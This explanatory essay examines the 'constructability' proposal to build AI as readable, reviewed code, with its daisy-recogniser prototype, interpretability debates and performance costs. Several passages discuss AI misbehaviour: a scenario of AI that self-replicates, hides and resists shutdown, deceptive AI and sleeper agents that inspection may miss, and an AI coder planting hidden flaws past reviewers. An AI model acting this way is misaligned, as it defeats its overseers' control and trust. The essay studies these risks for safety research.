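# Épiphanie Gédéon's case for building AI to be safe by design instead of inspecting it afterwards

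## The argument for readable AI over trained black boxes

Épiphanie Gédéon is a programmer and AI safety researcher who has worked at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris. In April 2024, Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of the center, proposed building advanced AI from ordinary code that people can read, edit and test, an approach they named "constructability". Developers make most AI today by training a neural network on large amounts of data, then try to find out what the finished network does. The main source for the proposal is *Constructability*, a post on the forum LessWrong to which both contributed equally.

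The rest of Gédéon's public record on AI is short. On Manifund, a site where donors back small projects, the pair asked for money for one to two months of follow-up work, most of it Gédéon's. Manifund's *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning* lists the project as not funded, with $0 raised. They also gave a talk at the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, monthly online meetings where researchers discuss how to put numerical guarantees on an AI system's safety. A recording, *Constructability* (2026), went up on LessWrong on 23 February 2026, but the talk dates from 2024, and *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2024 review* (Lummis, 2024) lists it among that year's sessions. A May 2024 post on AI that copies itself, Segerie's *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), also came from CeSIA. It is in the first person and a repost credits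 Segerie alone, so its opinions count here as Segerie's. No later public statement by Gédéon on constructability has turned up.

### Training, black boxes and inspection

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers go in, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Layers of simple units multiply them by other numbers, called weights, add up the products and pass the results along, and at the far end an answer comes out, perhaps a probability that the photograph shows a daisy. At first the weights are random and the answers are worthless. Training improves them by repetition. A training program gives the network an example, computes an error score L for its answer, and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, a procedure called backpropagation. It then changes every weight w by a small amount:

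w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows, and η is a small step size, so each weight moves in the direction that would have reduced the error. The process then repeats with the next example. Segerie and Gédéon describe this routine with some impatience as trial, error and backpropagation, "ad vitam eternam ad nauseam".

After enough of these steps the network may work very well, though nobody chose any of its weights. Its developers can print out every number, but they cannot tell from the printout what the network has learned from its examples or what it will do with an unfamiliar one. In that sense it is a black box. No single weight stands for "petal", and single units are not much more help, because a network can store many features across overlapping groups of units, which researchers call superposition.

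Post-hoc interpretability is the attempt to work out what an already trained network does. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether the network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. Sparse autoencoders split that activity into many features that a person might be able to label. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the activity to change the network's behaviour. In the most ambitious version, researchers hope to reverse-engineer the whole network into an algorithm that people can follow.

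### The argument in steps

Segerie and Gédéon do not number their premises, but their case comes apart fairly cleanly:

1. Training by repeated weight adjustment produces systems that people cannot read.
2. Inspecting these systems afterwards is unlikely to tell people enough to trust them.
3. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text that can write prose and code, are becoming able to program things that once seemed to need training.
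4. Developers should therefore use LLMs to write AI systems as readable code from the start, and review each change.

Few people dispute the first premise. The post supports the second with little more than a remark that its authors are "not very optimistic about post-hoc interpretability". The reasons are in Segerie's earlier writing.

The third gets a better argument, based partly on an experiment in which researchers used human preferences to teach a simulated robot to backflip. They also spent two hours writing a reward function, a formula that scores each attempt, but by their own account the resulting flip was "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on about 900 bits of feedback from a human judge. This suggested that a formula could not capture what makes a backflip good. Later, in a system called Eureka, an LLM wrote reward functions that outperformed those of human experts, so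 LLMs can sometimes put into code what people could not. The example supports step 4 less well, because only Eureka's scoring formula is readable, and the controller that learns from it is still a trained network. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge this gap when they say that they would write all of the agent's code explicitly. They also presented the plan as one for smarter and faster LLMs than those of April 2024, and LLMs have been improving in both respects since then.

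They claim four properties for a system built this way. One is that it would be *transparent*. Their example is a system that farms cobras when its job is to capture them, based on the old story of a cobra bounty that led people to breed the snakes. A network that did this might only look successful from outside. They expect that a reviewer would see the farming in a program with a separate part that defines the system's goal.

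Readable AI would be editable. Suppose a program that scores CVs starts marking applicants down for feminine markers. In a trained network, that association is spread over many weights, and the usual remedy is more training. Gédéon argues that in code it would be a visible node, which a programmer could delete without changing the rest.

The system would also be *overseeable*, since LLMs could review its code automatically and unit tests (short programs that each check one module) could test its parts separately. It could also be tested in simulation. A dishwashing robot could make its first mistakes in a simulated kitchen, and people would audit it before it entered a real one. Finally, the system would be *version-controlled*. Every change would be proposed in a pull request, which reviewers would examine and test before merging it into the program. Programmers could use git, the standard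 tool for tracking changes to code, to find out when and why a given behaviour was introduced.

The authors say none of this would make a powerful autonomous agent safe. If someone released one, they write, humans might simply get replaced, and it would not matter whether it was "white box or black box, or any color really". They list three options: create no autonomous general AI, keep one in a laboratory and align it with human aims, or keep a minimal one in a laboratory and have it produce safe artifacts. Constructability is a plan for making such artifacts, in the form of readable programs.

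Segerie's post on self-copying AI helps explain why reading the code would not be enough. Suppose a graphics processor costs a dollar an hour to rent, and an AI running on it can steadily earn that much. The AI can then pay to keep itself running, and it can use any extra income to pay for copies. Once copies are on private computers, only one has to survive for the AI to spread again. Everybody could know exactly how the program worked and still be unable to get rid of it. Segerie estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to copy itself, adapt, hide and resist shutdown would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

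### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The objection to inspecting models afterwards is older than constructability, and its best-known statement concerns much simpler systems. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) looks at the models that courts, hospitals and lenders use to score people. The usual response to an opaque model was to build a second, simpler one that imitates its outputs, and to call that an explanation. Rudin objects that if the explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be the original model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches less well, say 90% of the time, is wrong in the remaining cases, and the user does not know which ones those are.

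The main difficulty is that two models can give the same answers for different reasons. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin thinks this did not follow. Age and criminal history correlate with race in all the datasets Rudin used, so a model that never uses race can produce scores that an imitation "explains" by race. Saliency maps have a related weakness. Rudin shows an image for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are essentially the same, so the viewer learns which parts of the image the network uses but not how it uses them.

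Rudin proposed using models that are interpretable from the start, and calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. A list of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and correcting the data improved performance significantly.

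That strongly supports Segerie and Gédéon where the data already come in meaningful columns, such as age or prior arrests. The support is weaker for images and text, where such columns must first be extracted, and Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. A large program also may not be readable in the way Rudin's short rule lists are. Those lists suit a reader who can keep about seven things in mind at once, while a large program may be readable line by line and still be too much for any one person to understand as a whole.

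The COMPAS dispute also suggests that removing bias from the CV scorer is harder than it appears in the 2024 post. If the node for feminine markers is deleted, another feature that correlates with gender, such as a career break, may carry the same bias. With readable code, a reviewer can at least go through the remaining features and argue about each one. Rudin likewise claims only that bias is easier to detect and debate in interpretable models.

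### Can inspection do the job?

Segerie had argued for premise 2 eight months before the constructability post, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie was criticizing research on GPT-like models and explicitly excluded the interpretability of small models. Segerie mainly argued that interpretability could not catch a deceptive AI, which was what most of its supporters wanted it to do. The researcher Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability. Only the top two offered any means against deception, and Segerie put the field at level 2. Even a two-layer network was hard to interpret. Researchers in one study refined their hypothesis four times and recovered 86% of the network's performance, but still did not expect to reach an account that humans could fully understand.

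Segerie had a more basic doubt about listing every feature in a network and looking for the dangerous ones. A feature is not good or bad in itself. If a unit responds to pictures of guns, the network may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a dangerous gun. A system can also deceive through the way its parts interact with each other and with the world, even if no single part is dangerous. This is a good argument, but it also applies to plain code, where harmless-looking modules can combine badly.

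The post ends with the hope that AI systems will be "safe, by design", the starting point for constructability. But it also contains a warning that is in some tension with the later proposal. Segerie thought that rewriting GPT-4's abilities as modular C++ code would take more than human intelligence, and would be too dangerous because legible code is easier to optimise and might lead to recursive self-improvement. In 2024 Segerie and Gédéon listed the same danger among their concerns and replied that they did not expect their method to yield anything more powerful than deep learning. Gédéon was more cautious in the discussion on Manifund, saying that the pair had originally wanted to investigate GPT-like systems directly but were now worried about doing so. The proposal's list of projects still included "Constructible GPT".

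Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, rejected the contrast between design and inspection. In a reply to Segerie's post, he argued that safety by design comes from understanding what goes on inside neural networks, and that demanding a use for such research in advance is like asking Galileo to justify astronomy. The constructability post unintentionally gives his view some support. To argue that a plain-code program might one day beat AlphaZero, the game-playing network, it cites a study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. It suggests that people could perhaps extract what networks have learned piece by piece and then code it, which would make post-hoc interpretability a step in construction.

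In a review of the 2023 post, written around January 2025 after discussions with Gédéon and others, Segerie conceded that "out of reach" was now a little too strong for auditing deception, and that sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well. Segerie was also very surprised by Anthropic's finding that simple probes could catch "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide a harmful behaviour until a trigger appeared. It was still unclear whether the probes would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. Segerie also noted that a sparse autoencoder reconstruction that captures 65% of the variance in a network's activity amounts to a much poorer model than the original.

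By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, a leading group in the field, had given up on ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the team turned to concrete safety problems, with progress measured on test tasks. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the reasoning that a model writes out, and trying anything more complex only when those fail. Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team, by reporting that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is "probably dead". In remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that full understanding "hasn't really panned out". Nanda also sees no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability.

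Nanda (2025) does not conclude that people should stop looking inside networks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* draws on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet (the model's ability to tell that it is being tested), where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on this approach, and hidden goals are among the things they try to detect. A critic in *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that requiring every method to beat black-box baselines favors work that meets this standard, whether or not it adds to anyone's understanding. The same critic warns that newer tools, which describe a network's internal activity in words, can hallucinate the thoughts they are supposed to monitor.

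So premise 2 holds if "enough to trust them" means a complete reading or a guarantee, and Nanda would now agree with it in that form. But probes and steering have given real results on large models, so the premise is wrong if it means that inspection is useless. Inspection still leaves serious gaps. Segerie pointed out in the review of the 2023 post that sparse autoencoders trained on a sleeper agent while its trigger is absent would not reveal a deception feature. Segerie and Gédéon claim that plain-code AI, if it works, would be at least as safe as solved interpretability. Hardly anyone now expects interpretability to be solved in that sense, so the practical alternative to their plan is a set of partial tools that need few resources and have the advantage of working on the AI that people already use.

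## How a readable AI would be built, and what the prototype showed

Constructability keeps the repetition of ordinary training but changes what each round alters. Segerie and Gédéon would begin with a program in plain code, which an LLM might write, and then go round a loop:

1. A test or a reviewer finds something that the program does badly or cannot do yet.
2. An LLM writes a change to the code and submits it as a pull request.
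3. Unit tests check the module that changed, and the whole program runs in a simulation.
4. LLMs review the change, and so do people.
5. If the change passes, it goes into the program and the loop starts again.

The authors compare the LLM in step 2 to a translator that turns a reported problem into a pull request. It would program about as well as a very good human, but at a much larger scale. Deep learning is the only known way to make such a coder, and nobody can guarantee that the result is safe, so they would keep it in a laboratory and release only the readable programs it writes, after an audit. The simulator would also be a black-box neural network, a video generator such as Sora or Genie, because they think a complete simulator is too hard to write in plain code.

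In the comments under the post, a co-author explained how the loop might produce a program that plays Go. KataGo, a strong Go-playing neural network, would find the best move in each position and flag the moves that lost. An LLM would explain why the better move was better, and another would work that explanation into the code. The project's code repository, joy-void-joy's *Alexplainable*, describes a further stage of review. LLMs would merge small changes into a separate copy of the program. A pull request would go to the main version, for people or other AIs to review, only when that copy reached a milestone, such as a 5% gain in accuracy on one class of images. Human reviewers would make fewer small decisions, but each decision would cover more code.

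### From Voyager to the rewrites of 2026

The authors name two systems from 2023 as the closest to their plan. One is Eureka, which searches through many candidate reward functions and uses detailed feedback on each round to write the next. Its reward functions kept improving while staying short, an encouraging sign that a program can get better without becoming unreadable.

Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, is closer still to what Segerie and Gédéon propose. It writes functions as it plays and uses them to do more things, and people can read those functions to see what it can do. But Voyager learns while it acts in its world, whereas their agent would learn only in a training phase before release. LLMs would review its performance during that phase, and people would go through its library of skills and remove dangerous ones, such as "Combat humans". A household robot built this way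 could not teach itself to handle an unfamiliar kind of pan, so its owner would have to wait for a pull request that added the skill.

When the case was made in April 2024, its main evidence that a capable enough coder was on its way was Devin, an automated software engineer released the month before. Coding agents, LLMs that write, run and revise programs over many steps, have since completed much larger projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The original had 535,496 lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once, and the new version was ready to merge in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports a similar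 move at GitHub that produced 800,000 lines. It took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 in model use, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026).

So the second step of the loop no longer looks speculative. But each rewrite began with a working program that the agents could check the new one against, an advantage constructability would often lack. Paul Dix, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in an August 2026 post, thinks this objection underrates the Bun project, since AI can produce very complex software for anyone who can "build a verification system and give proper direction". That condition is hard to meet for a program that must recognise a flower, because labelled photographs can verify its answers but not whether it reached them for the right reasons. The GitHub project also did not address the hardest part of the problem, since its 800,000 lines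 run sessions, tools and calls to a model that is still a trained network.

### The flower recogniser

Segerie and Gédéon built a prototype of Alexplainable, which was meant to become a readable counterpart to AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network. The prototype covers one class, mostly daisies, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It is a hybrid system in which several very small networks each look for one part of the flower.

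The first step was to build an ontology, a graph showing which features make up which larger ones. In one test, the researchers spent half an hour writing a starting graph by hand. For each image, Claude wrote a detailed description, the researchers extracted a graph from it, and Claude merged that graph into the existing one. After ten images, the result contained some sensible chains, such as one in which construction company information and safety warnings made up posted signs, which were part of a temporary fence. It also contained stray nodes such as "dense" and "timestamp". More seriously, the graph grew linearly with the number of images. At that rate, a million photographs would produce a graph too large for anyone to read. The researchers hoped that Claude could tidy the graph periodically, but had not yet found a reliable way to do this.

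For the daisies they used a much simpler graph, in which a flower has a head, a leaf and a stem, and the head has petals and a disk. A program called Segment Anything did well at cutting the photographs into pieces. LLaVA, an open model that can interpret images, gave mixed results when sorting the pieces into petals, disks and so on. Claude did better but still made mistakes, so the authors sorted the pieces by hand. They had 2,000 positive examples for petals, 300 for disks and 579 for flower heads. Training an ordinary network requires only labels showing which photographs contain the flower, so having named parts means extra labelling.

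They then trained a network for each part, and fed the outputs of the lower networks into small layers that combined them:

| Part | What it works from | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petal network | pieces of images | 960 | about 90% |
| Disk network | pieces of images | 960 | about 90% |
| Leaf network | pieces of images | 960 | about 90% |
| Stem network | pieces of images | 960 | about 90% |
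| Flower-head layer | petal and disk outputs | 25 | 85% |
| Whole-flower layer | head, leaf and stem outputs | 25 | 76% |
| Ordinary network, for comparison | whole images | about 1,000 | 92% |

The ordinary network was wrong 8% of the time and the modular one 24%, three times as often. Half the test set was daisies, so guessing would score 50%. The modular network was also larger. Its four part networks and two combining layers have 4 × 960 + 2 × 25 = 3,890 parameters, nearly four times as many as the ordinary network. Its 76% accuracy is somewhat uncertain, since an earlier version of the post had 79% and the repository gives 75%.

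A more encouraging result came when the authors replaced the petal network with another one, trained from a different random start on slightly different data, and saw no noticeable drop in accuracy. Engineers expect to be able to replace a good module without rebuilding everything around it. In an ordinary network, such a swap would generally fail because the later layers depend on the particular features that the earlier ones happened to learn. But the swap would also have worked if the flower-head layer relied little on petals. Testing a deliberately broken petal network would have distinguished between the two explanations, but the authors report no such test.

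The prototype tested less of the proposal than its name might suggest. It tested whether small networks with separate jobs can be combined into a larger recogniser. This worked on one kind of flower, but accuracy dropped considerably. Trained networks still did all the recognising, and the automatic pull-request loop had not yet been built.

### When a part does not do what its name says

The repository's account of what the networks had learned is franker than the post's. In it, joy-void-joy reports that some of them turned out not to have learned the proper task when applied to whole images. They had been trained on isolated pieces against a black background, and in a full photograph the petal network found petals but the disk network did not pick out disks. Segerie and Gédéon show the same failure in their post and propose another pull request to patch it. They had also wanted each pull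 request to include a feature visualisation, a picture of what a network responds to most strongly, so that a reviewer could check it at a glance. These pictures were not interpretable, though the best of them suggested that the disk network responded to yellow disks.

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned about a similar problem in his essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers would call a procedure UNDERSTAND and then half believe that it understood. McDermott suggested giving it a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. A box labelled "disk" in a diagram of Alexplainable has the same problem, because the label records only what its makers intended.

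Gédéon pointed out on Manifund that the accuracy of the whole system doesn't show whether each part has learned its intended task. Even a one-layer network seems able to adapt to a part below it that has learned the wrong one. If the disk network responds to anything yellow, for example, the flower-head layer can learn to use that output during training, and the combined system will do quite well because daisies have yellow centres. But the disk network would fail if a programmer later reused it for a flower with a purple centre. Gédéon said that this kind of mismatch had occurred in the prototype before they corrected for it, and called the search for better measures one of the project's central questions.

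As a remedy, Gédéon suggested writing the combining layer in plain code. If the code requires a disk surrounded by many petals, it cannot adjust itself to a bad disk detector, so good overall accuracy would be evidence that each part works as intended. This seems right in principle, although a yellow-blob detector would still pass as a disk detector if the images showed only yellow-centred daisies. An early attempt to simplify the combining layers was discouraging, because training became erratic when the authors replaced a small trained layer with a fixed rule that took the average or maximum of its inputs. They wondered whether they could train with the adjustable layer first and swap in the fixed rule afterwards.

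### Who reviews the code

Plain code avoids some of this trouble, since a reader can follow what a function does whatever its name is, but it can still be written to mislead. A commenter on the post cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious. The flaw in a good entry may look like an honest mistake, so the commenter concluded that fully guarding against malicious code means guarding against all bugs. This matters especially for constructability because the authors do not trust the LLM that would write the code.

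The commenter suggested strict rules for the code the LLM may write, like those that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has for programs in C. Under the JPL rules quoted in the discussion, every loop meant to end must have a fixed upper limit that an automatic tool can confirm. A function may not call itself, directly or through others, and a task may not request new memory after it has started up. Such rules make a program run predictably and prevent whole classes of bugs, but they do not govern its purpose, so a CV scorer that followed them could still give women lower scores.

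Segerie and Gédéon put more weight on testing. The example they would follow is SQLite, a widely used database program with 590 lines of tests for every line of code. LLMs would write the tests, and other AI systems would look for gaps in them. At SQLite's ratio, a program the size of GitHub's would need about 472 million lines of tests. AI agents could probably write that many, but people could not read them all, so they would have to trust that the tests checked the right things. What to check is fairly clear for a database, because a query has a correct answer, but much less clear for a household robot.

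The Bun rewrite shows how a very large code change can now be reviewed carefully. The pull request added just over a million lines, which would take a person reading 400 lines an hour about 2,500 hours, more than a working year. Sumner relied on an existing test suite with over a million checks, and on reviews by Claude. At least two copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught real bugs, including one in code that looked plausible and compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

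Nineteen known bugs still got through, and Sumner's team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the old language and the new one but behaves differently. In one case, a line added a file to a list as part of checking a condition. The old language always ran the line, but the new one removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the file was never added. A reviewer comparing the two texts would have seen nearly identical lines. These bugs were accidents, but an author who wanted to deceive reviewers could look for such differences on purpose.

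People elsewhere also now read only part of what agents write. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) reports that nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 pull requests on one day in October 2026. That is about 135 each, or one every three and a half minutes of an eight-hour day. Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, and the engineers concentrated on the riskier ones and on cases where the reviewers disagreed. GitHub's rewrite was merged through 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), or about 6,250 lines each on average. Teammates reviewed the work, but Jovanović notes that no human read all of it. One team at OpenAI has stopped treating human readers as the main audience for its code. *Harness engineering* is OpenAI's account of a program written entirely by its coding agent, Codex.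 A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of that account quotes the company as saying that the code is "optimized first for Codex's legibility".

Human review can still be quite effective when changes are small. In March 2026, Microsoft's .NET team reported on ten months of pull requests from a coding agent in one of its most closely scrutinised programs. The agent opened 878 requests, and the team merged 535 of them, adding more than 95,000 lines, or roughly 180 per merged request. Of the agent's requests that reviewers decided on, they merged 67.9%, against 87.1% for Microsoft's own staff, so they were clearly not approving everything. However, a merged request is not necessarily correct, and the agent may have had different tasks from the staff.

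Constructability would need that sort of attention at the scale of the Bun and GitHub projects. Segerie and Gédéon foresaw this difficulty, writing that the code "might be huge" and that auditing it would take scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise more work than they can check themselves. In practice, LLMs would do most of the reading. When a commenter proposed a wider range of contributors, one of the two replied that the idea had been to use the same model throughout, and doubted that weaker reviewers would keep the system safe. Sumner's method shows that a model can find many of its own mistakes if it starts afresh. It does not show whether the model would report a flaw that another copy had planted deliberately, and a good test suite would not show this either.

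### The plan for further work

The Manifund proposal, which was never funded, would have taken up several of these problems. The project would first have extended Alexplainable to five randomly chosen ImageNet classes, automated as much of the process as possible and turned the small combining layers into plain code. The proposal also included a code language model made of understandable parts, a version of Voyager with pull requests, and simulations that improve as an agent uses them. It budgeted $5,000 for running models, chiefly Claude, because open models had proved unreliable. The most likely failure, according to the proposal, was that none of the tracks would yield results. A commenter on LessWrong thought the project needed a demonstration with text, and suggested rebuilding a tiny story-writing model in code, then changing the code to guarantee something about how parents and children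 in the stories treat each other.

The most useful criticism came from Manifund user Loppukilpailija, who offered money but expected the project to fail. Loppukilpailija wrote that the direction was "littered by skulls" and that fully plain code was not practical for the kinds of AI people worry about most. Loppukilpailija thought the valuable part would be replacing one big model with several smaller ones, at about the same performance. Even if each smaller model remained a black box, Loppukilpailija thought the whole would be much safer, with less room for hidden reasoning and a better chance of staying within its assigned limits.

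Gédéon expected most of the loss in performance to come in those first divisions. Loppukilpailija agreed and gave this as the reason to study them. Turning a white-petal detector into code is relatively easy, but it does not help much if nobody can break up the large and dangerous systems. Alexplainable had started with the easy part. Gédéon accepted this as a reason to work thoroughly on one step of the division, but worried that a collection of opaque models could fail "spectacularly" without precise review of how they fit together. As a compromise, Gédéon suggested leaving the models opaque and connecting them with human-readable code.

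## What readability costs in performance

An AI system is aligned if it does what its makers intend. The alignment tax is the extra time, money or computing power developers need to make an aligned system perform as well as an unaligned one, or the performance they lose if they spend no more. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the highest possible tax, an aligned system is useless, so people must choose between an unaligned one and none.

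According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them or helping them coordinate. The other is to lower it, for instance by improving the kinds of algorithm that people already know how to align. Constructability mostly takes the second approach, by trying to make readable programs good enough to compete.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability, which Leike would measure by the extra computation an aligned model needs at run time to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model must always make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. A development tax covers researchers' time, computing and human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is delay. OpenAI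 first took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions well, and later took about three.

Even a small tax can leave a safer design unused. Leike thought a company with a 10% performance tax might lose much of its business, because customers can switch between language models easily. The tax can also be negative. In one comparison, people preferred a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions over the original model, even though the original had more than 100 times as many parameters.

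Segerie and Gédéon hope for a negative tax too, with systems that run faster, train faster, need less data and are easier to modify than opaque ones. They don't list accuracy, and their flower recogniser scored only 76%, against 92% for an ordinary network. Leike's remedy of extra attempts would not have helped, because a fixed network gives the same answer to the same photograph every time. The prototype also had a development tax, because thousands of image pieces had to be sorted by hand.

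### Why hand-written AI lost

For several decades, much of AI research involved building systems from explicit symbols and hand-written rules, an approach now called "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. Its best-known products were expert systems. Programmers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into if-then rules, which the program chained together to reach a conclusion. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify blood infections and recommend antibiotics. It could also show a doctor which rules had led to its advice, which is much of what Segerie and Gédéon want from a readable AI.

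Such systems declined partly because they were hard to maintain. In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), the programmer Jiayi Weng describes how somebody typically adds a rule to fix one case, the rule breaks another, and after enough patches nobody dares to delete anything. Weng thinks that many hand-written rules were good enough but took too much work to maintain, and that coding agents have changed this, much as spinning machines changed the making of thread.

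The other reason was that people could not write down much of what they knew. People can recognise a friend's face, but they cannot write rules that work for doing so from the brightness values of pixels. Neural networks learned from examples instead. Cheap programming removes the first obstacle, but it is unclear whether it removes the second.

Segerie and Gédéon give several examples of useful plain code, including the Moon landing's autopilot, the LanguageTool grammar checker and Wolfram Alpha, which answers mathematical and factual questions. Two of their other examples are weaker because they relied partly on machine learning. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, learned from past questions how to weigh its evidence. The face detectors in cameras of the 2000s did not use deep learning, but the standard method still chose its features by training on thousands of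 pictures.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), drew a more general conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Putting expert knowledge into a system helps for a while, but computation keeps getting cheaper and the general method overtakes it. One of his examples is the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Sutton recalls that its reliance on massive search dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

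Segerie and Gédéon reply that the lesson calls for computation and search, not deep learning, and that their method would use both at scale. They are right about the wording, since *The Bitter Lesson* names "search and learning" as the two methods that scale, and neither has to involve a neural network. A coding agent that writes hundreds of programs, runs them all and improves the best is searching.

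But Sutton also considered the contents of minds too complex to build in, and wanted developers to supply only methods for discovering them. Constructability fits this point less well, because the prototype's graph of flower parts is a human idea built in by hand. An automatic loop that found its own concepts would avoid this objection during training, but the released program would still face it, because Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can" and Segerie and Gédéon rule out learning after release.

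Requiring readability also restricts the search, since reviewers must reject working programs they cannot follow. How much this reduces performance depends on how many good programs remain. Segerie and Gédéon call this open question "non-connectionism scalability", after connectionism, the approach to AI based on neural networks. They ask whether plain code or a hybrid system could beat AlphaZero at Go, or GPT-2, an early language model, at text. They think their proposal depends heavily on the answer.

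### Chess and ten million concepts

Their best historical evidence comes from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for years through small changes, each tested automatically. Between versions 1 and 10 its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 Elo, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent should score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

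points per game. With d = 780, E is about 0.99, so the later version would be expected to take 99 points out of 100 from the earlier one. This is good evidence that a program can improve enormously without getting longer. Length is not the same as readability, though. Weng points out that 500 lines in clean modules can be easier to maintain than 80 lines in which everything affects everything else.

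In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, and they later deleted the hand-written evaluation. The search is still ordinary code, so Stockfish is now a kind of hybrid, but its network has millions of weights, far more than the very small networks that Segerie and Gédéon would allow. Stockfish was already superhuman as plain code, and the network made it stronger. A user who only needed superhuman chess could have kept the readable program with little loss, but a company competing to have the strongest engine would have needed the network.

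The second argument is an estimate of how much code a mind might need. Someone who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years, without sleeping, would learn about 10 million concepts. At 10 lines of code each, these would take 100 million lines, which Segerie and Gédéon give as the size of macOS. They also quote a forecast that the developer of a 2030 model could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work. They put all the work behind Google's code at about 0.6 million years.

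The labour estimate looks more plausible now, because agents completed very large code rewrites in 2026. The estimate of 10 lines per concept is much less well supported. It assumes that each concept can be written down separately, but concepts modify one another. A "small" elephant, for example, is larger than a "large" dog. Ten million concepts form about 50 trillion pairs. If only one pair in a million needed its own line, that would add 50 million lines, not counting combinations of three or more. Some concepts may also need more than 10 lines. Even "petal" took 960 trained parameters in the prototype, and the resulting network was right only about 90% of the time.

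### Code against trained networks

When Segerie and Gédéon wrote their post, they had little direct evidence about code that competes with trained networks. There is now a fair amount, nearly all from games and control problems.

Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, had an LLM improve Python programs for three Atari games. In each game, the program matched or beat at least one of two standard reinforcement-learning methods. Training took 36 to 91 minutes, compared with hours for those methods. In Breakout, the program scored 353, while the networks trained with the two methods scored 302 and 443. But the program received the exact position, size and speed of every object, so it did not have to interpret the screen. The researchers also wrote the outline of each program and gave the LLM hints about strategy.

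A year later, Weng's coding agent reached 864, the maximum score in Breakout. An early version scored 387 because the ball had settled into a loop that hit no new bricks. The agent found this by watching a replay, and added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim when the score hasn't risen for a while. That raised the score to 507. A rule for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and adjustments for the end of the game brought it to 864. The first program read positions from the game's memory. A later one located the ball and paddle by their colours on the screen and also reached 864.

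Weng then ran the same procedure on 57 Atari games, without human hints and with a ban on reading the games' source code. On a scale where 1 is the level of a human player, the programs that worked from the screen had a median score of 0.32 after about a million steps of play, well above networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. By about 10 million steps the networks had caught up, with 0.88 and 0.92 in two versions against 0.81 for the programs.

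Weng gives Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must explore rooms and use keys in the right order, as a typical example of a game that simple rules do not suit. In one run, the program scored 400 points by replaying a memorised route of 86 blocks of moves. A person can read that program easily, but it contains no strategy and would probably fail if anything in the game moved.

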